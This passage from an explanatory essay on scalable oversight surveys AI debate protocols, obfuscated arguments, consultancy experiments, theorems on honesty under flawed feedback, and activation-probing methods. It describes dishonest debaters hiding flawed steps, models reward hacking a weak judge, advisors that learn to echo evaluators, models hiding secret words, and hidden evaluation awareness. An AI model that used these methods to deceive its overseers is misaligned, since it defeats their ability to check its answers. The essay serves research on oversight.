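The experiment would mainly measure how the two kinds of error change as the advisor gets further ahead of the doctors. If both fall toward zero, the honest-advisor view is right that the advisor will help. If advisors stay silent even when they plainly know a question is badly posed, more knowledge won't fix the problem, and developers would have to train them specifically to correct such questions.

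A second group of doctors could be trained in the clairvoyance test and in Kaplan's method of asking about the pieces, then use an advisor that gives only direct answers. If their patients did as well as the first group's, the machine-checking view would be right that careful askers can manage by themselves. I expect these doctors would catch most of the unclear questions and false presumptions but few of the handbook's deeper errors.

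The advisor might recognize an invented disease as a test and correct people more readily than it would in a hospital. A commenter in the oracle thread suggested mixing questions with known answers among real ones so that the oracle can't tell which are tests. Experimenters could do this with questions that contain mistakes about real drugs, and compare how often the advisor corrects those mistakes with how often it corrects mistakes about the invented disease. With real drugs, though, they could plant only mistakes that some expert already knows about.

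## Does breaking a question into parts expose errors or hide them?

Even a well-posed question can have an answer that takes a thousand steps to support. If a doctor asks whether drug B is safe for her patient, an AI advisor, Alice, may say "yes" and give an argument far too long for the doctor to read. In a debate, the doctor doesn't have to read it all, because a second AI system, Bob, leads her to the step where Alice goes wrong. Bob could do this in the dispute about prime numbers because he could count the primes himself. But Bob may know that Alice's argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is.

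### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The researchers fixed several problems with the rules, including one that let dishonest debaters say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system that made the statement and let the opponent question the copy. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning.

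They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer where nearly every step is right and neither debater can tell which step is wrong. A dishonest debater could often build one as follows. Alice has to defend "Drug B is safe." She picks a claim that would support it, such as "The liver clears drug B within a day." The claim should probably be true if her answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer. Then she defends the claim in the same way, and so on.

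If each new claim has an even chance of being true, the chance that ten in a row are false is about one in a thousand. So Alice has almost certainly said somewhere that a true claim implies a false one, and that step is the flaw. But she never found out which of her claims were true, so neither she nor Bob knows where the flaw is.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Alice says that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can't always tell which. If he could, he would be able to find the factors.

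They don't think this example would fool a real judge, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, whereas a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be easy to find. They worry more about ordinary subjects, where Bob may have no such explanation. They built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs, and saw no easier way to find the flaw than to look at every step.

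### Why a sound argument looks the same

The judge could simply distrust any long argument that depends on every step. Unfortunately, honest arguments are often like that too.

Suppose drug A is safe, and Alice has a correct argument for this with 1,024 steps, all of them necessary. Bob, who is now the dishonest one, says that there must be a mistake but that he can't find it. The doctor checks 20 steps at random and finds them all correct. On another day, Alice defends drug B with an argument of the same length that has one wrong step. The chance that 20 random checks all miss it is 98%. On both days, the doctor almost certainly sees 20 correct steps and two debaters who disagree about the remaining 1,004. If she follows any rule that leads her to accept the first argument, she will nearly always accept the second too.

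For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote partial honest arguments. Each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim at the bottom of the argument, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

They trace the trouble to how experts know things. A cardiologist may recognize a dangerous heart rhythm because she has seen thousands of them. To convince a layperson, she has to build a much longer argument from simple steps. She didn't reach her conclusion that way, so her expertise may not help her find an error in the argument. An advisor that has learned from millions of patients would presumably have even more difficulty finding such errors.

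Iterated amplification does no better. In this method, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of an AI assistant smaller ones. The person at the top sees only a few plausible replies. If one of them depends on a wrong reply ten levels down, she can look for the error only by opening branches at random. By Wiśniewski's theorem, if every step is valid, a wrong conclusion comes from a false premise or reply, but she can't use the theorem to locate it.

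According to Barnes and Christiano, people can therefore trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small or robust, meaning that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. This greatly narrows what debate can settle in theory. With debaters of unlimited power, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, and cross-examining saved copies extends this to the larger class NEXP. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think we can trust only conclusions in MA, which are roughly those that a fast checker with access to random numbers could verify from one written proof.

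### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by giving up the narrowing. In their doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her complete argument in steps a person could judge. Bob checks every step, so he can find a flaw anywhere in the argument, and the human judge rules on the step he disputes.

This assumes that the debaters can write out and read the whole argument. If Alice has written a large computer program, she must explain how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An argument that splits into 99 parts at each of three levels has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Computers can manage that many, but with six levels there would be nearly a trillion.

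*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate's transcript a judge has to inspect, and concludes that very few human judgments can be enough even for complex tasks. Most of the effort goes into working out which judgments to ask for.

### Letting Bob give odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. They first published the protocol in June 2025. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

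1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous one and she correctly predicted the direction of the discrepancy. She loses points if she got the direction wrong. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities. The stakes rise from round to round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

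Suppose Alice's argument needs all 99 of its subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1-in-99 chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only about one percentage point. If she hides the flaw among 99 parts again in the next round, he is off by about one in ten thousand. Alice gains almost nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

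A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true argument. He can put a little doubt on each of 99 true subclaims and conclude that the argument as a whole probably fails. An honest Alice is safe from this only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

If a conclusion needs all 99 parts, ρ is 99, so with a 1% doubt about each part, the doubt about the conclusion can be as high as 99%. If ρ is 4, the same doubts about the parts limit the doubt about the conclusion to 4%.

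(The 2025 version stated stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem was wrong as a result. Three researchers who have since become coauthors found the error. The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.)

The proof assumes that Alice knows a stable argument for the true answer and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. Even then, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

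Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's or somewhat greater. The proof's estimate of how much he needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the proof is useful only when Alice divides her claims into a few parts at each step. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving added that Bob also needs to know what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice could steer the debate through arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

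Barnes, replying to the same post, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the result should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She noted that the post didn't claim it should be. She thought nobody had doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled, since the judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem is that true arguments that look the same also lose, and they still lose under the new protocol. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from the 2020 experiments.

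Jacob Pfau, another participant, suggested that many people hadn't realized that only the acceptance of true arguments was at stake, so the result should change their views significantly. Protection against false arguments is worth a lot if the hospital can safely give another drug whenever Alice fails to make her case. But if every alternative is worse, rejecting a true argument could kill the patient.

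### Penalizing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses immediately, or picks a part at random for the next round.

Suppose everyone agrees that drug A is safe if most of 99 published trials are sound and favorable. Alice claims that 66 of them are. If the drug fails this test, at most 49 are, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of those claims at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding a false one, without knowing anything about any particular trial beforehand.

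If Alice says that 50 of the 99 trials are favorable, one false claim among them would remove her majority. A random check would catch that lie with a probability of only 1/50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The rules instead let him object that her majority is too fragile, and Alice then loses even if all 50 trials are sound.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. Each part of the argument gets a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example with 66 trials, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each trial can have a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or a little under 4. If errors have overturned the conclusion and Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, he has at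 least a 1/ρ chance of landing on an error. ρ equals the number in the corrected definition of stability.

The advantage grows with the number of levels. Suppose the soundness of each trial depends on 99 further claims, and each of those depends on 99 more that people can judge directly.

| Alice's argument at each level | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | ρ³ (three levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 parts hold, and it needs a majority | 17 | about 4 | 64 |
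| 50 of 99 parts hold, and it needs a majority | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 parts hold, and it needs them all | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgments. With two-thirds majorities throughout, one run of the debate takes one human judgment and has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a false answer. About 300 runs raise that minimum to 99%.

The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together.

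Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. They count Bob and the judge as a single checker, who can see the whole argument but can learn whether a bottom claim is true only by getting a human judgment on it. To be right at least 99% of the time, any such checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgments, where d is the number of levels and ρ is the fragility at each level. For the argument that needs all 99 parts at all three levels, that is about 950,000 of the 970,299. So when the only argument for a true answer is large and fragile, better rules of debate won't let a judge accept it cheaply. (Fragility does little harm in a small argument. One that needs both of its two parts has a ρ of only 2.)

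The bound does not rule out every approach. It treats human judgment as a black box, which gives answers but can't be inspected. A proof checker can be inspected, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest. That would take many of the most fragile arguments out of the debate, since a proof fails if any step is wrong. The bound also assumes that Bob has no knowledge of his own. Barnes's main hope for a better protocol was to identify the arguments in which the debaters would have found any flaw, and a Bob with expertise might help with that.

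### Questioning one advisor without an opponent

All these protocols assume an honest debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call this assumption particularly concerning and ask what a checker can achieve with one untrusted advisor. Their checker is a program that can occasionally ask a person for a judgment. The advisor supplies all the human judgments its conclusion depends on. The program verifies that the conclusion follows from them and asks a person about a few of them, chosen at random.

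This works if the conclusion would still hold with a small fraction of the judgments wrong. If that fraction is 1%, an advisor with a false conclusion must have falsified more than 1% of its judgments, and 300 random checks would find at least one of these with a probability of about 95%. The advisor must also commit to its list of judgments at the start, by sending a short numerical summary of it, so that it can't make up entries to suit the questions.

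Other researchers have proved that no such method works for every computation, for much the same reason that fragile arguments are hard to debate. Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on every human judgment isn't worth much. They add that asking several people and taking the majority answer can make a task more robust. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. Asking several people protects against a careless reader, but a small random sample of clauses will probably still miss one disastrous clause in a thousand.

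*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes questioning more efficient by rewinding the AI advisor between questions, which can't be done with a human witness. The checker saves the advisor's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another. The advisor can't adjust its second reply to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. In a test on computations with up to 67 million calls to a judge, the checker needed a median of about 76 calls. The judge was a simple program that recognizes handwritten digits, so the test measured efficiency and not human judgment. The method fails if the advisor can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. Many of today's AI agents can do this, so the method won't work on them unless the checker also rewinds their tools.

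In both protocols, human judgments are correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who makes mistakes while checking. She accepts a claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. One of their examples is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts.

Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and, when the schedule is sound, each check correctly passes 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, the advisor's reply is unclear or the person makes a mistake.

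| Random checks | Chance of accepting a schedule with one conflict | Chance of accepting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

Here she is more likely to accept the bad schedule than the good one, however many checks she makes. To accept 97% of sound schedules after 300 checks, she could get only one check in 10,000 wrong. Zhang and colleagues show that smaller checks can still help if each is so easy that people almost never get it wrong. Comparing two entries in a schedule might be that easy, but deciding whether a step in a medical argument is sound probably isn't.

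### What judges have done in experiments

Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Most experiments have instead compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor (the consultant) argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setup. Kenton and others removed the hidden passage in some tasks in 2024, and in those tasks debate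 did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that experiments from 2024 also showed that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

Forcing an advisor to defend an answer it doesn't believe makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore uses "open" consultancy, in which the advisor defends its own answer. In the tests, on programming and logic puzzles, adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate for three of five pairs of models, according to the companion post *When does debate help a weak judge?*

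The results are more encouraging with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their final verdicts correlated more strongly with the facts after a debate (0.41) than after a consultation (0.20). Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single advisor, and chose again. The table also includes two AI models that judged debates.

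| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single advisor | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The gains for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Random guessing between the two statements would have scored 50%. Debate moved people from somewhat below that to somewhat above it, which is still far less accurate than a hospital would need.

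Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

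This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. A short critique can point out one wrong line in a competition problem, but Kenton and colleagues concede that the limit also rules out detailed explanations that might have helped the judge.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try to train a prover and an estimator. They used small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about one half.

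Guan and Hou believe they found a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training, not just an effect of small models. Their evidence doesn't really separate the two explanations, because the protocol can't work if models can't yet split a claim into relevant parts. They acknowledge that the results don't refute the theory. Their debates were also shallow, and they didn't test any hidden flaws.

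The same is true of the other debate experiments. In Carro and colleagues' study, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which is too few to hide a flaw among a thousand steps. These experiments show that a critic often helps a judge evaluate a short argument, but the problem of obfuscated arguments arises in long ones.

### What would settle it

Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the 2020 report had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation, and that the field needs question sets designed to provoke it. Barnes wants well-trained judges who study each case in depth. She would also test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline. Pfau proposed questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A debater has to argue from what would be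 natural or elegant, and it isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like.

Two measurements would matter most. The first is how often a dishonest debater can hide a flaw from an equally capable opponent. Researchers could take hard questions with known answers, reward one model for building long arguments for wrong answers, and count how often a second copy of the model finds the bad step. Barnes thinks it plausible that her recipe fails for many claims, under weak assumptions about what the debaters know. If the second copy usually finds the flaw, the original form of debate may be good enough.

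The second is how fragile honest arguments are. The model would look for the most robust argument for each true answer, and the researchers would work out ρ at each level. They could then use Li and colleagues' theorem to convert ρ directly into the number of human judgments that a doctor would need. Some medical questions should have robust arguments. The evidence that a common drug works may come from dozens of trials, so a few bad ones wouldn't change the answer. But whether a new drug will interact with a patient's rare enzyme deficiency may depend on a single long chain of reasoning about chemistry. If that argument were broken into parts, the doctor could check many of the steps but would be very unlikely to check the one that mattered.

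## Can judging an advisor's answers make it honest?

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train an advisor. They reward the answers the judge accepts and hope the advisor will still be honest when nobody can judge its answers. As with the diamond in the vault, the advisor may instead learn to say what its judges would believe. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized this problem and proved two theorems about it.

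### Truthfulness and honesty

In their definitions, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the advisor's own best guess. Suppose a question is about some fact Y, and the advisor answers y. The answer is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o)

where o is everything the advisor observes, and P_A is probability according to its own model of the world.

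A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a wrong call because one of them was wrong. His call is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules his linesmen's correct reports because he wrongly suspects them of taking bribes also makes an honest but untruthful call, though here the fault is his own.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide once an advisor is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer. This result helps developers, who usually can't see what an advisor believes and so can't reward honesty directly. If they could reward true answers on every question, the advisor would always maximize its chance of reward by giving its best guess.

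This kind of honesty is fairly undemanding, because an advisor that gives drug A a 51% chance of being safe counts as honest if it says "Drug A is safe." A doctor would want to know the probability, but Friedl and colleagues study plain assertions because today's language models mostly make those.

### What the feedback rewards

One of their examples is an advisor that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer supplies the feedback. They draw the situation as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another. Its main parts are:

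- Y, whether the code is correct
- Q, the question "Is this code correct?"
- D, the advisor's answer
- E, the engineer's own verdict
- U, the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 if it doesn't

Arrows run from Q to D, from D to U, and from E to U. For simple code, an arrow also runs from Y to E, because the engineer can see whether the code works. That arrow is missing when the code has a failure too subtle for her to find. No arrow runs directly from Y to U, so the code's correctness can affect the reward only through the engineer.

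Suppose two advisors each train on 1,000 pieces of code. One is honest and can always determine whether code works. The other is an evaluation simulator, which gives its best prediction of the engineer's verdict. (This is the human simulator under a broader name, since the evaluator could be a machine.)

| The engineer's labels | Honest advisor's reward | Simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 are right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
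| She always misses one kind of bug, which 30 pieces contain | 970 | 1,000 |
| She mislabels 30 pieces at random | 970 | 970 |

The second row illustrates the first theorem. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable advisor is a simulator. A mistake is learnable if the advisor's guess about the verdict, given all it observes, would differ from its guess about the truth. Random slips aren't learnable, because nobody can predict them. In the third row, the simulator's best guess is always the truth, so the two advisors give identical answers.

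"Fully capable" means earning the highest possible expected reward, which real systems seldom do. If the engineer's blind spot affected only one piece of code in 1,000, an honest advisor would lose 0.1% of the reward, and training might well stop before so small a difference affected the advisor's behavior. For real systems, the theorem therefore implies that learnable mistakes push training away from honesty, but training could still produce an honest advisor despite a few of them.

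The second theorem covers the first row. Training may produce a simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as she would make mistakes elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, saying whether the code is correct and saying what the engineer would conclude. Both goals lead to the same answers on all 1,000 pieces, so an advisor that pursues either one perfectly earns the full reward. The answers differ only on code with subtle failures, which the training didn't include.

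### Which views the assumptions affect

The second theorem applies only if, for all the developers know, training could produce any of the equally capable advisors. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no training based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest advisor. That follows only if the same is true of all such training, which seems doubtful. For example, gradient descent may find simple solutions more easily than complicated ones, and honest advisors may be simpler. The proposals to penalize a reporter for complexity or computing time are meant to exploit differences like this.

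The theorem means that developers need some reason besides good scores to expect an advisor to be honest. It doesn't refute the view that they can train an advisor to report what it knows. It also doesn't establish how often training produces a simulator, which might happen in half of all runs or in one in a million.

Both theorems apply only when the evaluator makes mistakes. A good proof checker almost never does, so the theorems are not an argument against asking only for machine-checked proofs. However, when a doctor asks about a patient, an advisor with a perfect record on proofs might still tell her what she would believe anyway.

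Debate and decomposition make the evaluator more accurate, so an honest advisor and a simulator would differ on fewer questions. But the problem of obfuscated arguments suggests that the evaluator will still make some mistakes, and the second theorem applies if the evaluator is wrong in even one situation outside training.

The first theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, which isn't true of self-fulfilling forecasts. The counterfactual oracle meets this condition, because nobody reads the answers that earn a reward. Its scoring rule encourages accurate forecasts of anything that people will later measure. Friedl and colleagues consider this a different problem from theirs, because a scoring rule needs the true outcome and works by offering a reward in the situation at hand. They want training to produce an advisor that stays honest when no reward is offered,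 including about facts that nobody will measure.

They also assume that the advisor's model contains the same variables as the real world, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This excludes concepts such as miasma, which match nothing in the world. These assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so dropping them is unlikely to help.

But under the paper's assumptions, an advisor could meet the definition of honesty and still never correct a badly posed question, because every permitted answer states the value of a variable. If a doctor asks on which day of the week her patient should take drug B, an advisor that is honest in this sense will name a day, unless somebody has included "none" among the possible values. It can't explain that drug B would harm the patient.

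### Does Scientist AI escape?

Friedl and colleagues remark that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI, whose Predictor only estimates how likely statements are to be true. They don't argue the point at length. Bengio (2025) had already given a partial answer in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that predates the theorem.

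Bengio admits that separating facts from people's claims in the training data doesn't fully solve ELK, because the Predictor may know things that it doesn't report. But he argues that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor wouldn't lie. At worst, it would call a statement true or false only if people could have deduced that themselves, and otherwise answer "unknown".

For uncertain events, he would ask whether a statement such as "The probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95" is true. That statement is either true or false even though the harm is uncertain, so the same argument applies.

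We can test this on the code example. Suppose the data state as fact that certain pieces of code are correct and others aren't, and that a proof backs every statement. The Predictor could learn any of three meanings for "correct":

| Meaning learned | Fits all the training data? | Verdict on code with a subtle failure |
|---|---|---|
| The code works | yes | incorrect |
| People could prove that the code works | yes | unknown |
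| The code would pass an engineer's usual checks | yes, if the checks never erred on these pieces | correct |

Bengio's argument covers the first two meanings. The third is the evaluation simulator again, which gives confident false answers. More data of the same kind wouldn't rule it out, because it fits those data too. So unless something else rules it out, a Predictor could do worse than withhold what it knows.

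A better defense is that training the Predictor favors some explanations over others. Its designers expect simple, factual explanations to prevail, and if they do, the second theorem doesn't apply. It is unclear whether this holds for a Predictor that knows far more than people, because Christiano and colleagues think that simulating a person could then be simpler than translating the Predictor's knowledge into human terms.

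When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hard, Bengio named this problem, that the meanings of statements might drift during training. He has arguments that they shouldn't, but he can't completely rule it out. He suggests checking that the Predictor uses words as an ordinary language model would. This check would reveal a Predictor that used "correct" in some bizarre way, but it might not reveal the third meaning, because an ordinary language model learned the word from people who miss the same bugs.

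### Looking for what a model knows

The theorems concern training that depends only on an advisor's answers. Developers can also examine the advisor's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates one property from these numbers.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually find the right answer in a model's activations even when the model gave the wrong one.

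The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between when the model is truthful and when it isn't. This doesn't mean it was right 89% of the time. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. If AUROC were 0.9 when the model is truthful and 0.3 when it isn't, recovering 89% of the gap would raise 0.3 to about 0.83. On questions harder than those used to fit the probe, the method recovered 75% of the gap, which would raise 0.3 to 0.75.

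These results were encouraging, especially for the harder questions, but the researchers had created the errors themselves by training models to make them in response to one name. An advisor that learned during ordinary training to say what people believe might not store the truth in a form that is so easy to access.

Probes also have a version of the original problem, because a probe fitted to people's labels may find the model's prediction of what people would say. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the general difficulty of distinguishing a system's beliefs from its other representations. An advisor that can predict a doctor's mistakes must represent her false beliefs somewhere, and a probe could find those instead of the advisor's own.

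*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that fit probes with no labels, or with labels only for easy questions. Most of the methods found whatever feature stood out most. When the task was to tell true political claims from false ones, many sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no settled answer. A good method should have given the opinions middling scores, but many gave them scores at least as confident as those for the mathematics. One method marked every liberal opinion as correct. Combining methods sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people need these methods most when they have no correct answers to compare with.

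### Asking one model about another

A probe works only for the question it was fitted to. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. For example, they told a model to behave like a pirate and asked it the color of the sky. They then gave its activations to a copy of the model, with the question "What is the model's goal?", and trained the copy to reply "To sail the Seven Seas." They often withheld the activations from the instruction itself so that the copy couldn't simply read the instruction.

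Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples. Besides questions about instructions, their systems learned to classify texts and to predict the words before or after a passage from its activations. (An activation oracle answers questions about a model, whereas the oracles of older texts answer questions about the world.)

In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word it had learned never to say. The activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The oracle matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks. But Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong, and it wasn't trained to express doubt.

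Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, got much worse results on more realistic tasks. When they asked an activation oracle what answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept outputting 10, even when the answer was −8,369. Across a varied set of reasoning problems, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful.

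Their most revealing test used puzzles with and without a necessary fact, such as a swimming pool's dimensions. They took neutral phrases from the model's reasoning on the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones, so that the words were identical but the model's internal state should have differed. The activation oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

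An activation oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. It might reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, or it might have learned the answer in training. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about politically censored facts, they got comparable or better answers without using any activations.

By June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had improved the training and raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also argue that some earlier failures came from a habit of answering "no". On one test of whether a model was deferring to its user, the original activation oracle's yes-or-no answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But the probability it gave to "yes" separated cases of deference from the others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. The habit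 can't explain all the failures, since Jakkli and colleagues found an AUROC of at most about 0.6 on a similar test.

The improved systems still often invent answers. One remedy is to ask ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items had an answer that met the threshold.

Agreement doesn't help if the activation oracle has learned to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected that training one on the activations of a model with a secret word would make it better at finding that word. In the clearest case, it got worse:

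| Activation oracle trained on | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| the original model, which had no secret | 94% |
| a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the activation oracle that failed to name it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse any request for the secret. But the result is a concern for a hospital that plans to train a separate activation oracle for its own advisor, because the oracle may learn to ignore whatever the advisor persistently conceals.

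The wording of the question also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers put the two options in both orders and average the results, in case the oracle is biased toward whichever comes last. Their question also presupposes that the model believes one or the other. One version forces a choice between the two words, so a model with no belief would still seem to have one.

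### Explanations without correct answers

All these systems learned from examples whose correct answers people knew. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained together without such answers. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both improve as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

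The Anthropic researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When an early version answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can check this against the model's actual beliefs, but the researchers showed that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

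Nobody judges the descriptions for plausibility during this training, so it doesn't reward them for being believable. But it can still reward false descriptions, since they can be just as useful as true ones for rebuilding an activation. Christiano and colleagues had raised this objection to rewarding answers for their usefulness to a second AI system.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small model by starting the training with deliberately false descriptions. The resulting system explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for one trained normally, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal system's claims were plausible. For Anthropic's much larger system, 64% of claims about general themes were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were.

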